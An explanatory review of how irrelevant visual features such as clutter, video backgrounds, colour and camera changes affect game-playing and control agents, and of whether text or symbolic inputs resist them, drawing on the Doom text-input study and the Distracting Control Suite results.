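# How Irrelevant Visual Features Affect Game-Playing Agents, and Whether Symbolic or Text Inputs Resist Them

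## What counts as an irrelevant feature, and how robustness to it is measured

Robustness to irrelevant visual features is how well a game-playing agent maintains its performance when the screen changes in ways that don't affect the game. For example, the scenery behind a running figure may move, a car may turn from yellow to red, or objects that do nothing may appear. Robustness is studied mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, but it also matters for general-purpose language models that play from screenshots. A common proposed remedy is to replace the image with a map of labelled regions, a list of objects with their positions, or a description in words. Experiments on this remedy are hard to compare because they change different things on the screen and measure the loss in performance in different ways.

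### How a pixel policy works

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, typically the change in the score. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts this rule to increase the total reward. A pixel policy takes the raw screen image as its observation.

The standard early example is *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games. Their agent received the video, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the set of possible actions, but not the internal state of the emulator, the software that imitates the console. The researchers turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area and stacked the last four frames so that the network could detect movement.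 They discarded colour and other parts of the picture to save computation and to suit their software.

The network was convolutional. Such networks apply learned spatial filters to find local patterns in a grid of data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In the Atari design, 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels feed 32 filters of 4 by 4, then a layer of 256 units, then one output for each action. This structure doesn't mark a ball as more important than a cloud, so the network can learn the difference only from its errors in predicting reward. The method was the same for every game, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

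Two training algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network), from Mnih and colleagues, trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and removes the incentive to change them much in a single update.

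### Nuisance features and invariance

Let s stand for the task state, meaning everything that affects rewards or what happens next in the game, and let n stand for everything else that alters the picture. The observation is then

o = g(s, n),

where g is the process that draws the screen. The feature n is a nuisance if the reward for an action a depends on s and a alone, and if the same holds for the next task state: P(s′ | s, n, a) = P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is invariant to the nuisance if

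π(g(s, n)) = π(g(s, n′)) for every s, n and n′.

Redrawing the irrelevant part of the screen never changes what a fully robust agent does. A distractor is an irrelevant feature that an experimenter adds on purpose.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, give a closely related definition and illustrate it with an agent walking beside a pond in a park. The agent's position on the path is the task state, and the ducks, passers-by and changing light are nuisance. In their model, n follows its own rule, and neither the agent's actions nor s can influence it. This makes it harder to handle than random static, because a learner that models the world by predicting its next observation can learn to predict the nuisance too. Nuisance can also multiply the number of states to learn about. With 100 positions on the path and 1,000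 arrangements of ducks, a method that treats every combination as a separate state has to learn about 100,000 states when 100 would be enough.

If n changes neither rewards nor transitions, the best action and the best total reward obtainable from s are the same for every n, so in principle an agent loses no reward by being invariant to n. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of control tasks with visual distractors, relies on this property. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a more permissive version, in which the reward is a sum of two terms and the agent's actions don't influence one of them. A policy that is optimal for the other term alone is then optimal for the whole problem, even though the uncontrollable term changes the score.

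The argument also assumes, as Efroni and colleagues do in their model, that the agent can recover s from the observation. A moving background that hides the agent's limbs violates this assumption. Any resulting drop in performance is partly due to missing information, which invariance cannot restore.

A feature can be relevant even if the agent can't control it. In Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm must touch a target, the agent can't move the target, but the reward depends on the target's position. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, suspect that many methods do badly on Reacher because they keep information about what the agent's actions influence and neglect the target. They also point out that information an agent discards under one reward may be essential under another, so whether a feature is irrelevant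 depends on the task. Invariance alone doesn't show that an agent plays well, because a policy that always presses the same button satisfies the equation above.

A feature that has no effect on the game can still correlate with the right action during training, which is a harder problem. To model this, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write the observation as h(f(s), g_θ(s)). Here f produces the features that keep their meaning in every level, g_θ produces the ones that change from level to level, θ identifies the level, and h combines the two. The irrelevant features are computed from the state, so they can carry information about it. For example, if clouds scroll backwards while a character runs forwards, their position within one level reveals how far the character has come, which the independent nuisance of Efroni and colleagues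 could not do. A policy that relies on such a cue is following a shortcut, as the policies that failed in Pong and Sonic did.

### Four forms of input, and who removes the nuisance

| Input form | What the agent receives | Who removes the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The screen image | The learner, guided by reward |
| Segmentation map | An image with a class label at each pixel | The designer, who picks the classes; also a separate model if the labels come from the image |
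| Object list | Names, positions and sizes of objects | The designer, who picks the objects and properties; also a detector if the list comes from the image |
| Text | Sentences about the scene | The designer, who writes the sentence templates, or a captioning model |

Symbols such as segmentation maps, object lists and text can be supplied from the game's internal state, with no perception errors, or extracted from the image by a detector or captioning model, which can make mistakes. *Language is Power* (Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2019) compared words, segmentation maps and images in the shooting game Doom. It used supplied symbols, with sentences generated from the labels and positions that the game software provides, and names image captioning as another way to produce the same kind of text.

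The source of the symbols affects what an experiment can establish. If the designer's description is a function t(s) that leaves out n, every policy that reads it is invariant to n, even one with random weights, because π(t(s)) does not contain n. That robustness comes from the designer's choice of t, not from learning. With extracted symbols, the agent reads d(g(s, n)), where d is the detector, and a busy background can affect the policy by causing detector errors. Song and colleagues observe that the large-scale agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 received internal maps of object locations instead of the rendered screen a human player sees, so their strong play is poor evidence about how irrelevant visual features affect agents.

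Symbolic inputs can also contain irrelevant features. A designer who lists every object includes the irrelevant ones, and when Schwartz and colleagues filled a Doom level with unnecessary items, their descriptions grew to over 250 words. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that even a game's internal state may hold unused or redundant variables. A designer can also make the opposite mistake and leave out relevant information, which training cannot recover.

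### Three kinds of test

A trained-with-nuisance test includes the nuisance in both training and evaluation, to measure whether an agent can learn the task at all despite it. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a study of world models (learned models that predict future states), trained every model on images with two distractors, then trained further models with more. *StarWM* (2026) trained agents separately on plain backgrounds, video frames in random order and coherent video. It trained the coherent-video agents for 3 million steps and the others for 1 million, to give the coherent-video agents time to converge. A nuisance can thus lengthen training, an effect that a table of final scores does not show.

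An unseen-nuisance test changes the nuisance after training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such tests using contexts, the seeds or lists of settings that each fix one version of the environment. The agent trains on one set of contexts and plays, without further learning, on another. The difference between the two sets matters a great deal. Freed and colleagues trained agents with moving video backgrounds and tested them on held-back videos, so training encouraged the agents to ignore backgrounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) changed the colours of Atari games for agents trained only on the originals, so nothing in training had penalised those agents for relying on colour.

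The third kind of test removes a cue the agent relied on. Blüml and colleagues altered Pong so that the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent. The ball remains visible and the game gets no harder, so a drop in score suggests that the agent had been inferring the ball's position from the paddle. Adding a distractor would not have exposed this, because the paddle would still have indicated where the ball was.

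Song and colleagues analyse a linear control problem that makes it plain why success in one test does not guarantee success in another. The agent observes two transformed copies of the state, W_c s and W_θ s, one above the other. The matrix W_c is the same in every level and W_θ is drawn afresh for each. Both are semi-orthogonal, which here means that multiplying either copy by the transpose of its matrix gives back s exactly. Suppose the best action is P s. In a single training level the policy can then compute

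a = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = P s

for any number α whatever. All of these policies act identically in training and earn the same reward, with the nuisance in full view. On a new level, with a new W_θ, only the policy with α = 1 is sure to act correctly. For a one-step version of the problem Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot eliminate the part of the policy that reads W_θ. In their experiments the gap between training and test grew roughly with the square root of the size of the irrelevant part.

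An agent that fails when the background first changes might have coped after training on varied backgrounds, so its failure does not prove that the task is unlearnable from pixels. An agent can also pass a test with unseen irrelevant features while still depending on a shortcut. In the Atari experiments of Blüml and colleagues, agents that worked from objects were largely unaffected by new colours but lost much of their score under most changes to the gameplay.

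### Absolute scores, relative drops and random play

Suppose policy A scores 100 on the original game and 60 with a nuisance added, while policy B drops from 30 to 27. A policy that presses buttons at random scores 20 in both conditions.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 100 | 30 |
| Score with nuisance | 60 | 27 |
| Relative drop | 40% | 10% |
| Drop after subtracting random play | 50% | 30% |

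Someone choosing a policy for the cluttered game needs the absolute score, which is 60 for A and 27 for B. The relative drop measures how much of its own score each policy loses, and B loses less. But random play would earn 20 of B's points. Above random play, A falls from 80 to 40 and B from 10 to 7, and the bottom row gives the share of learned skill that each loses. B still loses a smaller share, but the ratio between the two losses is smaller, and B had very little skill to lose.

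Changing a game can also change the score from random play, so Blüml and colleagues measure that score separately in the original and altered versions. If random play earned 26 in the altered game, A would be 34 points above it and B only 1. The losses would then be 57.5% for A and 90% for B, which would reverse their robustness ranking even though neither policy played any differently.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses a related measure, the generalisation gap, which is the training score minus the test score. It is 40 for A and 3 for B. A random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, so the survey recommends judging by test performance first and using the gap to break ties, or where predictable behaviour matters more than a high average. The same advice seems right for relative drops, since the image-based agents in the Doom experiment were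 the least affected by added clutter but still scored well below the others.

Rankings also change in practice. *TaskSense* (2026) compares its own agent with DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, on simulated-body control tasks. With standard backgrounds, DreamerV3 averages 777.3 and TaskSense 708.4. When a new natural image appears behind the body at every step, DreamerV3 falls to 397.0, a drop of about 49%, and TaskSense falls to 490.2, a drop of about 31%.

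Games use different scoring scales, so researchers often combine results using a human-normalised score, (agent − random) / (human − random), where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference. The score depends on whose play is used as the reference, and *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that both the random and human values vary across the literature. Schulman and colleagues instead set random play to 0 and the best result in their own comparison to 1, so adding a stronger method changes the scale.

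## Doom described in words, as segmentation maps and as images

*Language is Power*, the 2019 Doom experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, introduced the comparison between descriptions, segmentation maps and images, and the claim that agents reading text are "more robust" than agents using vision. The researchers trained small networks on short shooting tasks, years before general-purpose language models played games from text. Their results are therefore evidence about how the form of the input affects learning, but a poor guide to what current systems can do.

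### ViZDoom and its scenarios

The experiments ran in ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 first-person shooter Doom. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) lists what the platform provides besides the screen image: the depth of every pixel, a top-down map, an image that marks which object occupies each pixel, and the names and positions of the visible objects. This information comes from the game engine and contains no recognition errors. In Wydmuch and colleagues' 2016 and 2017 competitions, the bots received only the plain screen, because the organisers wanted to test play from raw visual information.

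ViZDoom also lets researchers build their own levels and set their own rewards, which made it easy to add clutter. Schwartz and colleagues used these scenarios:

| Scenario | Task | Reward for staying alive | Reward for a kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Aim at a single target and shoot it | −1 | 100 |
| Health Gathering | Collect health packs | 1 | 0 |
| Take Cover | Dodge incoming missiles | 1 | 0 |
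| Defend the Center | Turn on the spot and shoot approaching enemies | 0 | 1 |
| Defend the Line | Shoot enemies while dodging missiles | 0 | 1 |
| Super Scenario | A mixture of the others | 0 | 1 |

In Defend the Center, the total reward is the number of kills, while in Basic the agent loses a point for every step it takes to find and shoot the target.

### From the screen to a sentence

The text generator starts from the engine's segmentation map and cuts the view into vertical strips, which the paper calls patches. The first version had three patches, and the researchers later added an outer left and an outer right. Within each patch, the generator counts the objects of each type and uses two distance thresholds to class each object as close, mid-range or far from the player. It then picks one of ten sentence generators at random for each patch to turn the counts into a sentence.

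Schwartz and colleagues wanted the description to contain only what a human player could work out from the screen, so it gives no exact distances, leaves out objects beyond the player's field of view and locates everything relative to the player. They also kept the front patch narrow so that the agent could use it as a gun sight. This solves part of the task in advance, because an agent in Basic can do well by turning until the description puts the monster in front and then firing. An agent that reads pixels has to learn which columns of the screen lie in the line of fire.

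Because the sentences are chosen at random, their wording is itself a nuisance feature that the text agents had to learn to ignore. If the ten generators always produce different wordings and the draws are independent, a scene with three patches can be described in 10³ = 1,000 ways that mean the same thing, and a scene with five in 100,000.

The number of objects, however, has a limited effect on the length of a text description. With P patches, T types of object and three distance classes, a description needs at most 3PT phrases. Three patches and four types of useless object give at most 36 phrases, whether the level holds 40 such objects or 400. In the image, each extra object in view changes more pixels.

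### Four inputs and three networks

Neural networks take numbers as input, so the researchers replaced each word with 50 numbers from GloVe, a published set of word vectors learned from large amounts of text, in which related words have similar numbers. A description becomes a grid with one row per word. The text network slides filters down this grid, covering 3, 4, 5, 8 or 11 words at a time, with eight filters of each width. A pooling step keeps the strongest response of each filter, and two layers of 32 and 16 units lead to the output.

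The raw images and the segmentation maps went through a convolutional network with 8 filters of 6 by 6 pixels, then 16 filters of 3 by 3, then two layers of 32 and 16 units. The classes in the segmentation maps were coded as numbers. The fourth input was a list of 90 numerical features from the game engine, which went through a plain network with two layers of 32 and 16 units. The list rounded some quantities into categories, which lost some information about the game's state.

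The researchers trained both DQN and PPO agents on each input. The PPO agents used a second network to estimate the value of each state. The researchers did five runs with different random seeds to measure how much the results depended on chance.

The image network was smaller than the 2013 Atari network of Mnih and colleagues, which had twice as many filters in each layer and a much larger hidden layer. ViZDoom's raw 640 by 480 output also has about 44 times as many pixels as that network's input frames, although Schwartz and colleagues also tried a reduced version. A low score for the image agents may therefore be partly due to the network.

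### Filling the level with useless objects

To test robustness, Schwartz and colleagues spawned large numbers of objects that had nothing to do with the task. The agents learned in the cluttered levels, so this is a trained-with-nuisance test. The average number of words in a description depended on both the amount of clutter and the number of patches:

| Scenario | 3 patches | 5 patches | 11 patches | 21 patches |
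|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no clutter | 23 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| Basic, light clutter | 111 | 160 | 215 | 256 |
| Basic, heavy clutter | 176 | 271 | 440 | 600 |
| Defend the Center, no clutter | 28 | 28 | 29 | 33 |
| Defend the Center, light clutter | 73 | 109 | 162 | 180 |
| Defend the Center, heavy clutter | 112 | 178 | 272 | 374 |

Without clutter, using more patches adds only a few words, since most patches contain little to describe. With heavy clutter, going from 3 patches to 21 more than triples the length of the description, because objects previously covered by one count are split across patches. Heavy clutter makes the Basic description about 8 times as long with 3 patches and about 22 times as long with 21. The amount of clutter that reaches the text agent therefore depends on how many patches the designer chooses.

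Clutter lowered agents' performance with every form of input. Agents given text usually still scored highest, while those given raw images lost least but scored far lower throughout. The paper reports results only as curves of average reward, so readers can't calculate the exact relative drop for Defend the Center or any other cluttered level.

Some of the loss may be due to missing information. A useless object in front of an enemy hides it from the map and the text as well as the image, because the engine labels only what is visible. The text agents' network also took a fixed number of words, padding shorter descriptions with zeros and cutting off longer ones. The paper describes an input of 200 words but also treats the length as an adjustable setting. If the limit stayed at 200, an average description of Basic with heavy clutter and five patches would have lost its last 71 words, including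 any mention of an enemy in them.

### The claim that text is more robust

The claim holds for absolute scores in the cluttered levels but not for how much clutter lowers scores. The small drop in the image agents' scores is weak evidence that images resist clutter, because those scores were already low without it. Judging the drop would require the final scores and the score of random play in each level.

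Comparing text with raw images also changes two things at once: the form of the input and whether the agent has to recognise what is on the screen. The image agents had to learn from reward alone which pixels belonged to an enemy, while the text agents were told by the engine which enemies were present. The descriptions also reduced clutter to counts and left out the walls, floor and lighting. An agent given a perfect list of enemies would have the same advantage without any language.

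Schwartz and colleagues argued that perfect recognition alone can't explain why the text agents did better. The segmentation maps also came from the engine without errors, and the text described the same raw information.

The answer can be made more exact. Suppose the description is a function of the segmentation map, apart from the random choice of wording. Any policy that reads the text could then be reproduced by a policy that reads the map, which would first generate the sentences and then act on them. The best reward obtainable from the map is therefore at least as high as the best obtainable from the text:

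V*(map) ≥ V*(text).

If text agents still score higher, the text must have been easier to learn from with the networks and amount of training used. This is the paper's best evidence for using descriptions.

It doesn't establish that language caused the improvement, however. The text labels each object as close or far, which the generator can calculate from the object's distance to the player. A segmentation map shows distance only through an object's apparent size and position, so the supposition that the text can be derived from the map may be false. The counts in the text may also add information, since two overlapping enemies of the same type form a single region in a map of classes. The inputs also went through different networks. The text network used word vectors that already reflected the meanings of words, while the map network received arbitrary numbers for the classes.

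The researchers also tested whether the text agents did well because dividing the screen into three coarse patches had made the game simple. They raised the number of patches from 3 to 31, which produced descriptions of over 400 words, and found that the text agents' performance didn't depend on the number of patches. With 31 equal patches on a screen 640 pixels wide, each patch covers about 21 pixels, so the horizontal position is no longer very coarse. This is good evidence that a few left, right and front labels don't explain the whole advantage. But the finer descriptions still merged objects of the same type within a patch, grouped distances into broad classes and left out the scenery. A network given the same counts and distances as plain numbers would have shown whether the words themselves helped. The 90-number agent comes close to this control, but its features had lost some of the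 state, and the paper doesn't match them item by item to the sentences.

### Limits that the researchers stated

Schwartz and colleagues warn that a designer must be able to describe the state exactly, with rules or a learned system, and may omit something the agent needs. They compare choosing a description to choosing rewards or a training algorithm, which also need care. They expect errors to accumulate when a model writes the descriptions from images, and suspect that the agent would then need extra information, such as what it had seen earlier. Their own descriptions gave only the positions of things, though they note that a generator could also describe movement.

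They recommend language mainly where a description already exists or is easy to write, where opinions and advice matter, and where the state consists of many unrelated measurements. A feature vector puts such measurements in an arbitrary order, and a network can be sensitive to that order. Doom fits the first case because the engine's labels convert easily into sentences. A game without such labels would need a recognition system first.

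Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the use of such descriptions and found no consensus on how to design them. They ask researchers to justify their choices and to report the attempts that made an agent worse. Their advice matters for the Doom result because Schwartz and colleagues tried different patch sizes, patch numbers, distance thresholds and sentence lengths, and such tuning can favour an input with many settings over a raw image with few.

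### Later comparisons in Doom

*Semantic State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2020), a workshop version of the paper, repeats the claim of greater robustness. Later ViZDoom studies by other researchers changed the level's textures or the form of the text, but none repeated the clutter test comparing descriptions with images.

The closest comparison of images and segmentation maps is by Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*. PPO agents learned to fight eight of the game's built-in bots on a single map, reading either the colour image, a segmentation map, or both. For the maps, Huang used either the engine's perfect labels or the predictions of a segmentation network. The scores are average kills per match, from 400 matches played by the best agent for each input:

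| Input | Training map | New open map | New maze-like map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 15.2 | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Perfect segmentation map | 15.2 | about 15.3 | 9.1 |
| Predicted segmentation map | 15.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

On the training map, the image agent did as well as the agent with perfect labels, whereas image agents trailed far behind in the Doom experiments of 2019. Huang used a larger image network, with three convolutional layers and 128 output features. This fits the suspicion that a weak network held back the earlier image agents, though the tasks also differed. On the new open map, the image agent beat the agent with perfect labels. Removing visual detail doesn't guarantee better play in a new place, because some of the detail may be useful.

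Agents given both the image and the segmentation map did better than agents given only one of them, with 19.3 kills on the training map using perfect labels and 19.2 using predicted ones. Huang then changed the wall textures. None of the agents had trained with altered textures. The image agent lost 11% of its score, while the combined agent lost 1% with perfect labels and 5% with predicted ones. The combined agent was also more robust in absolute terms. Huang treats this as a side experiment that needs more textures before it supports a firm conclusion. Each input is represented by one selected agent, so the scores don't show how much the drop would vary between training runs.

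How much a texture change harms a pixel policy also depends on the textures used in training. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) compared ViZDoom agents that learned from pixels from scratch with agents that used features from vision networks pretrained on other tasks. The agents trained from scratch failed on new textures when training had little or no texture variation, while the agents with pretrained features coped without any. But when training included many textures similar to those in the test, the agents trained from scratch reached the highest final performance. A designer can therefore deal with changing textures by varying them in training, without replacing the image input.

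The same work also found, outside Doom, that features describing geometry were best for exploration, while features describing object classes were best for navigating to a target. So a ranking of inputs from one kind of task may not carry over to another. The sentences that Schwartz and colleagues used suit tasks where the right action depends on the visible objects, but they would give little help in an empty maze, where the agent needs to know where the walls are.

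Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, also used Defend the Center, but with a different kind of text. They converted the screen into a 40 by 25 grid of characters representing brightness and added the distance at each position, taken from the game engine. This text names no objects and still includes the background. A small network with 1.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) learned from about two hours of one researcher's play and killed 178 enemies in 10 episodes. Four general-purpose language models, which received the same information but weren't trained on the game, together killed 13 in 28 episodes.

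The game kept running while the language models took 0.6 to 13 seconds for each decision, so the difference doesn't measure how well they understand text. When Golchinfar and colleagues had each decision cover five times as much game time, the small network totaled 10 kills and the language models 6. The experiment had no screenshot condition and no added clutter, so it can't show whether text is the better input. It does show that text input can still depend on how the screen looks. The researchers kept the on-screen status display on in every test because the small network had trained with it, and removing it would have changed the characters along the bottom of the grid.

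## Moving backgrounds, colours and cameras at rising intensity

The 2019 Doom experiment did not show how quickly a pixel-based policy gets worse as the image gets busier. Other researchers increased visual distractions gradually, first in Atari games and then in simulated control tasks, where a number sets the strength of each distractor. Most of their agents took images as input, and the size of the drop in performance indicates how much a cleaner input could help.

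### Driving videos behind Atari games

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black background of Atari games with videos of moving cars. Their software swapped every pure black pixel in a frame for the matching part of a video, and it used consecutive video frames so that the background moved smoothly. They trained agents on 16 games, most with black backgrounds, using DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. A2C trains a policy alongside an estimate of how much reward each state leads to, and ACKTR adds a limit on how far one update can change the policy. This is a trained-with-nuisance test, because the agents trained with the videos present and the training and test backgrounds came from the same 840 videos.

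Zhang and colleagues also filled the background with random noise in four of the games, to check whether any changing background would do the same harm. In all four, agents did best on black, worse on noise and worst on video. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR scored nearly as well on noise as on black but far lower on video. In Beamrider, no algorithm learned a good policy on noise or video. Video made the policy fail completely in some of the 16 games and caused only a small drop in others. The paper presents these results only as learning curves, so the relative drop for each game is unknown.

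Noise is easier to handle, probably in part because it averages out. The network's first filters cover 8 by 8 pixels. If the noise is independent in each pixel, averaging all 64 divides its standard deviation by √64 = 8. Neighbouring pixels in a video vary together, so averaging removes much less of the variation. Objects in a video, such as a passing car, also have edges and a direction of travel, as game objects do.

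An agent whose score drops only slightly when a video background is added may be ignoring the whole screen, not just the video. Zhang and colleagues suspected this when video backgrounds made little difference to agents controlling four simulated bodies, so they replaced the entire observation with noise. PPO and A2C still learned policies as good as those trained on real images. These policies were open-loop, meaning they produced a sequence of actions without reacting to the screen. They thought this might also explain the small drops in some Atari games. They also got very different scores from two public implementations of the same algorithms, so their comparison of backgrounds is more trustworthy than their ranking of algorithms.

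Unmodified Atari games can also contain irrelevant visual features, so a score on the original game is not always a score without distractions. Robotank, for example, displays a count of the enemy tanks destroyed. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) introduced a world-model method for scenes with irrelevant content that learned better than the DreamerV2 world model in Robotank, Demon Attack and Yars' Revenge.

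### Why later tests use simulated bodies

Most of the later experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite (DM Control), a set of physics simulations in which the agent applies forces to a simple body to make it run, balance a pole or reach a target. These are control tasks rather than games, with no opponent to beat or levels to complete.

Researchers use these tasks because the original scenes are plain. The lighting, background and camera view never change, so every change in the picture reflects a change in the task. An added distractor is then the only source of irrelevant change, and it can alter the picture without affecting the physics. By 2021 the best methods also solved DM Control about as well from images as from the body's true positions and speeds, so a large drop after adding distractors can't be due to a general inability to learn from images.

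The scenes are also simple, which limits how far the results apply to games. Most of these tasks show one body and perhaps a target, whereas a game may show many moving objects, only some of which matter. The results are therefore better evidence about backgrounds, colours and camera angles than about irrelevant objects like those in the cluttered Doom levels.

### Three distractors with adjustable strength

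Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, added three distractors to six DM Control tasks. A scale β from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour changes, and the number of videos sets the difficulty of the background. The researchers defined two standard levels that combine all three:

| Distractor | How the strength works | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
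| Camera | Angles of up to 90° × β, and a distance between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the original | up to 9°, 0.95 to 1.15 times | up to 18°, 0.9 to 1.3 times |
| Colour | Each colour channel of each object shifts by up to β in either direction | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Background | Number of different videos | 4 | 8 |

In the static version, the software randomly picks a camera position, a set of colours and a single video frame at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end. In the dynamic version, the camera position and colours change gradually during the episode, and the video plays.

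All three are nuisance features, but the policy has to handle them differently. A new background doesn't change the pixels that show the body, so the policy can succeed by ignoring the rest of the image. A new camera angle moves, rotates and resizes the body in the image, so the same joint angles produce a different picture and the policy has to compensate for the viewpoint.

Stone and colleagues tested two algorithms. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy and an estimate of future reward, and gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. QT-Opt trains only the estimate, and chooses each action by sampling candidates and searching near the ones with the highest estimates. The researchers ran each algorithm in three versions: with unchanged images, with one random crop of each image (a technique called RAD) and with an average over two random crops (DrQ). Cropping shifts the picture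 slightly, so the network trains on the body in different positions. Every agent used the same image network design and trained for 500,000 steps, with five runs for each task.

### Distractors that appear only after training

In the first experiment, the agents trained on the plain scenes and then met one distractor at a time, which makes it an unseen-nuisance test. All methods lost more as the distractor grew stronger. The best ones lost half their score at these points:

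- a colour scale of 0.6
- a camera scale of 0.2, which allows angles of up to 18°
- a background containing less than 10% distracting video, blended with more than 90% of the original scenery

The three scales have no common unit, so the numbers don't strictly rank the distractors. Even so, the background result is striking because the score had halved while the original scenery was still dominant. Whether the distractors moved or stayed still during an episode made no apparent difference.

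### Training with the distractors present

Training with a distractor helped most with backgrounds, somewhat with camera changes, and hardly at all with colours, which the agents had already handled fairly well. As Stone and colleagues added more background videos to training, scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

An agent can score well in training and still fail to generalise. *DRIBO* (2021) compared its own method with RAD and two others on DM Control tasks with video backgrounds. RAD and the other two could reach high scores in training but scored substantially lower on test videos.

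Movement affected scores in this experiment, unlike in the first. Agents that trained with moving cameras or playing videos scored higher than those that trained with still ones. Stone and colleagues suggest that the moving versions offered more variety because the distractor changed every frame instead of every episode.

Distractors also weaken the signal that trains the network to pick out what matters in the image. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) points out that estimates of future reward are poor early in training. They are still good enough to train the image network on a plain scene, where there is little to see besides the body, but when a video is playing they can be too noisy for the network to learn to separate the body from the background.

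### Scores with all three distractors

The next table gives the average score out of 1,000 over the six tasks. Each agent was evaluated at the same level of distraction it was trained on.

| Method | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
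| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

Even in the static version of the easy level, SAC with RAD lost 78% of its score and QT-Opt with RAD lost 61%. The two had scored nearly the same on plain scenes, so those scores were a poor guide to which would cope better with distractors. At the medium level with moving distractors, the best method kept only about 13% of its original score.

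To find out how much of the remaining score depended on seeing the body, Stone and colleagues also trained agents with the camera turned away from it. At the medium dynamic level, agents that could see the body barely did better than those that couldn't, so almost all the benefit of seeing it had disappeared.

At the medium dynamic level, SAC without cropping lost 68% of its score and SAC with RAD lost 89%. They ended up with nearly the same score, 86 and 89, so SAC with RAD lost a larger percentage only because it had started much higher.

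Cropping made the high scores on plain scenes possible, but part of its benefit may come from how the benchmark frames its images. Tomar and colleagues argue that the standard images put the body in the centre, so cropping removes irrelevant parts of the picture. In their experiments with video backgrounds, flipping and rotating the images, which remove nothing, gave no such advantage.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks, even for the same algorithm. With easy static distractors, QT-Opt with RAD kept 75% of its score on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger, but only 19% on Reacher. With moving distractors, it kept 41% on the spinning task and 44% on Reacher.

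These results date from 2021. Later methods have raised scores on control tasks with distracting backgrounds, so the table does not show the limit of what pixel policies can achieve.

### Why the combination does more harm

Suppose that each distractor, when used alone, leaves an agent with a certain share of its clean score. If the distractors acted independently, the shares would multiply. An agent that kept 80% with one distractor and 50% with another would keep 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% with both. Stone and colleagues compared this prediction with the actual scores. The table gives their results for the two methods with RAD:

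| Level | Method | Camera alone | Colour alone | Background alone | Predicted for all three | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | SAC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Easy, static | QT-Opt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | SAC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Easy, dynamic | QT-Opt | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, static | SAC | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
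| Medium, static | QT-Opt | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | SAC | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Medium, dynamic | QT-Opt | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The actual share was lower than predicted in every row, as well as in the eight rows for DrQ. The gap was small for SAC with easy static distractors and largest when everything moved. At the medium dynamic level, QT-Opt's actual share was a third of the share predicted from the separate effects.

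Subtracting the score of blind play would make the effect look larger. Suppose for illustration that a blind agent earned 10% of the clean score. At the medium dynamic level, QT-Opt would then have kept (0.52 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.47 of its visual skill when the camera varied, 0.90 when colour did and 0.81 when the background did. Multiplying these shares gives a prediction of 0.34 for all three together, but the actual share would be (0.13 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.03, about a tenth of that.

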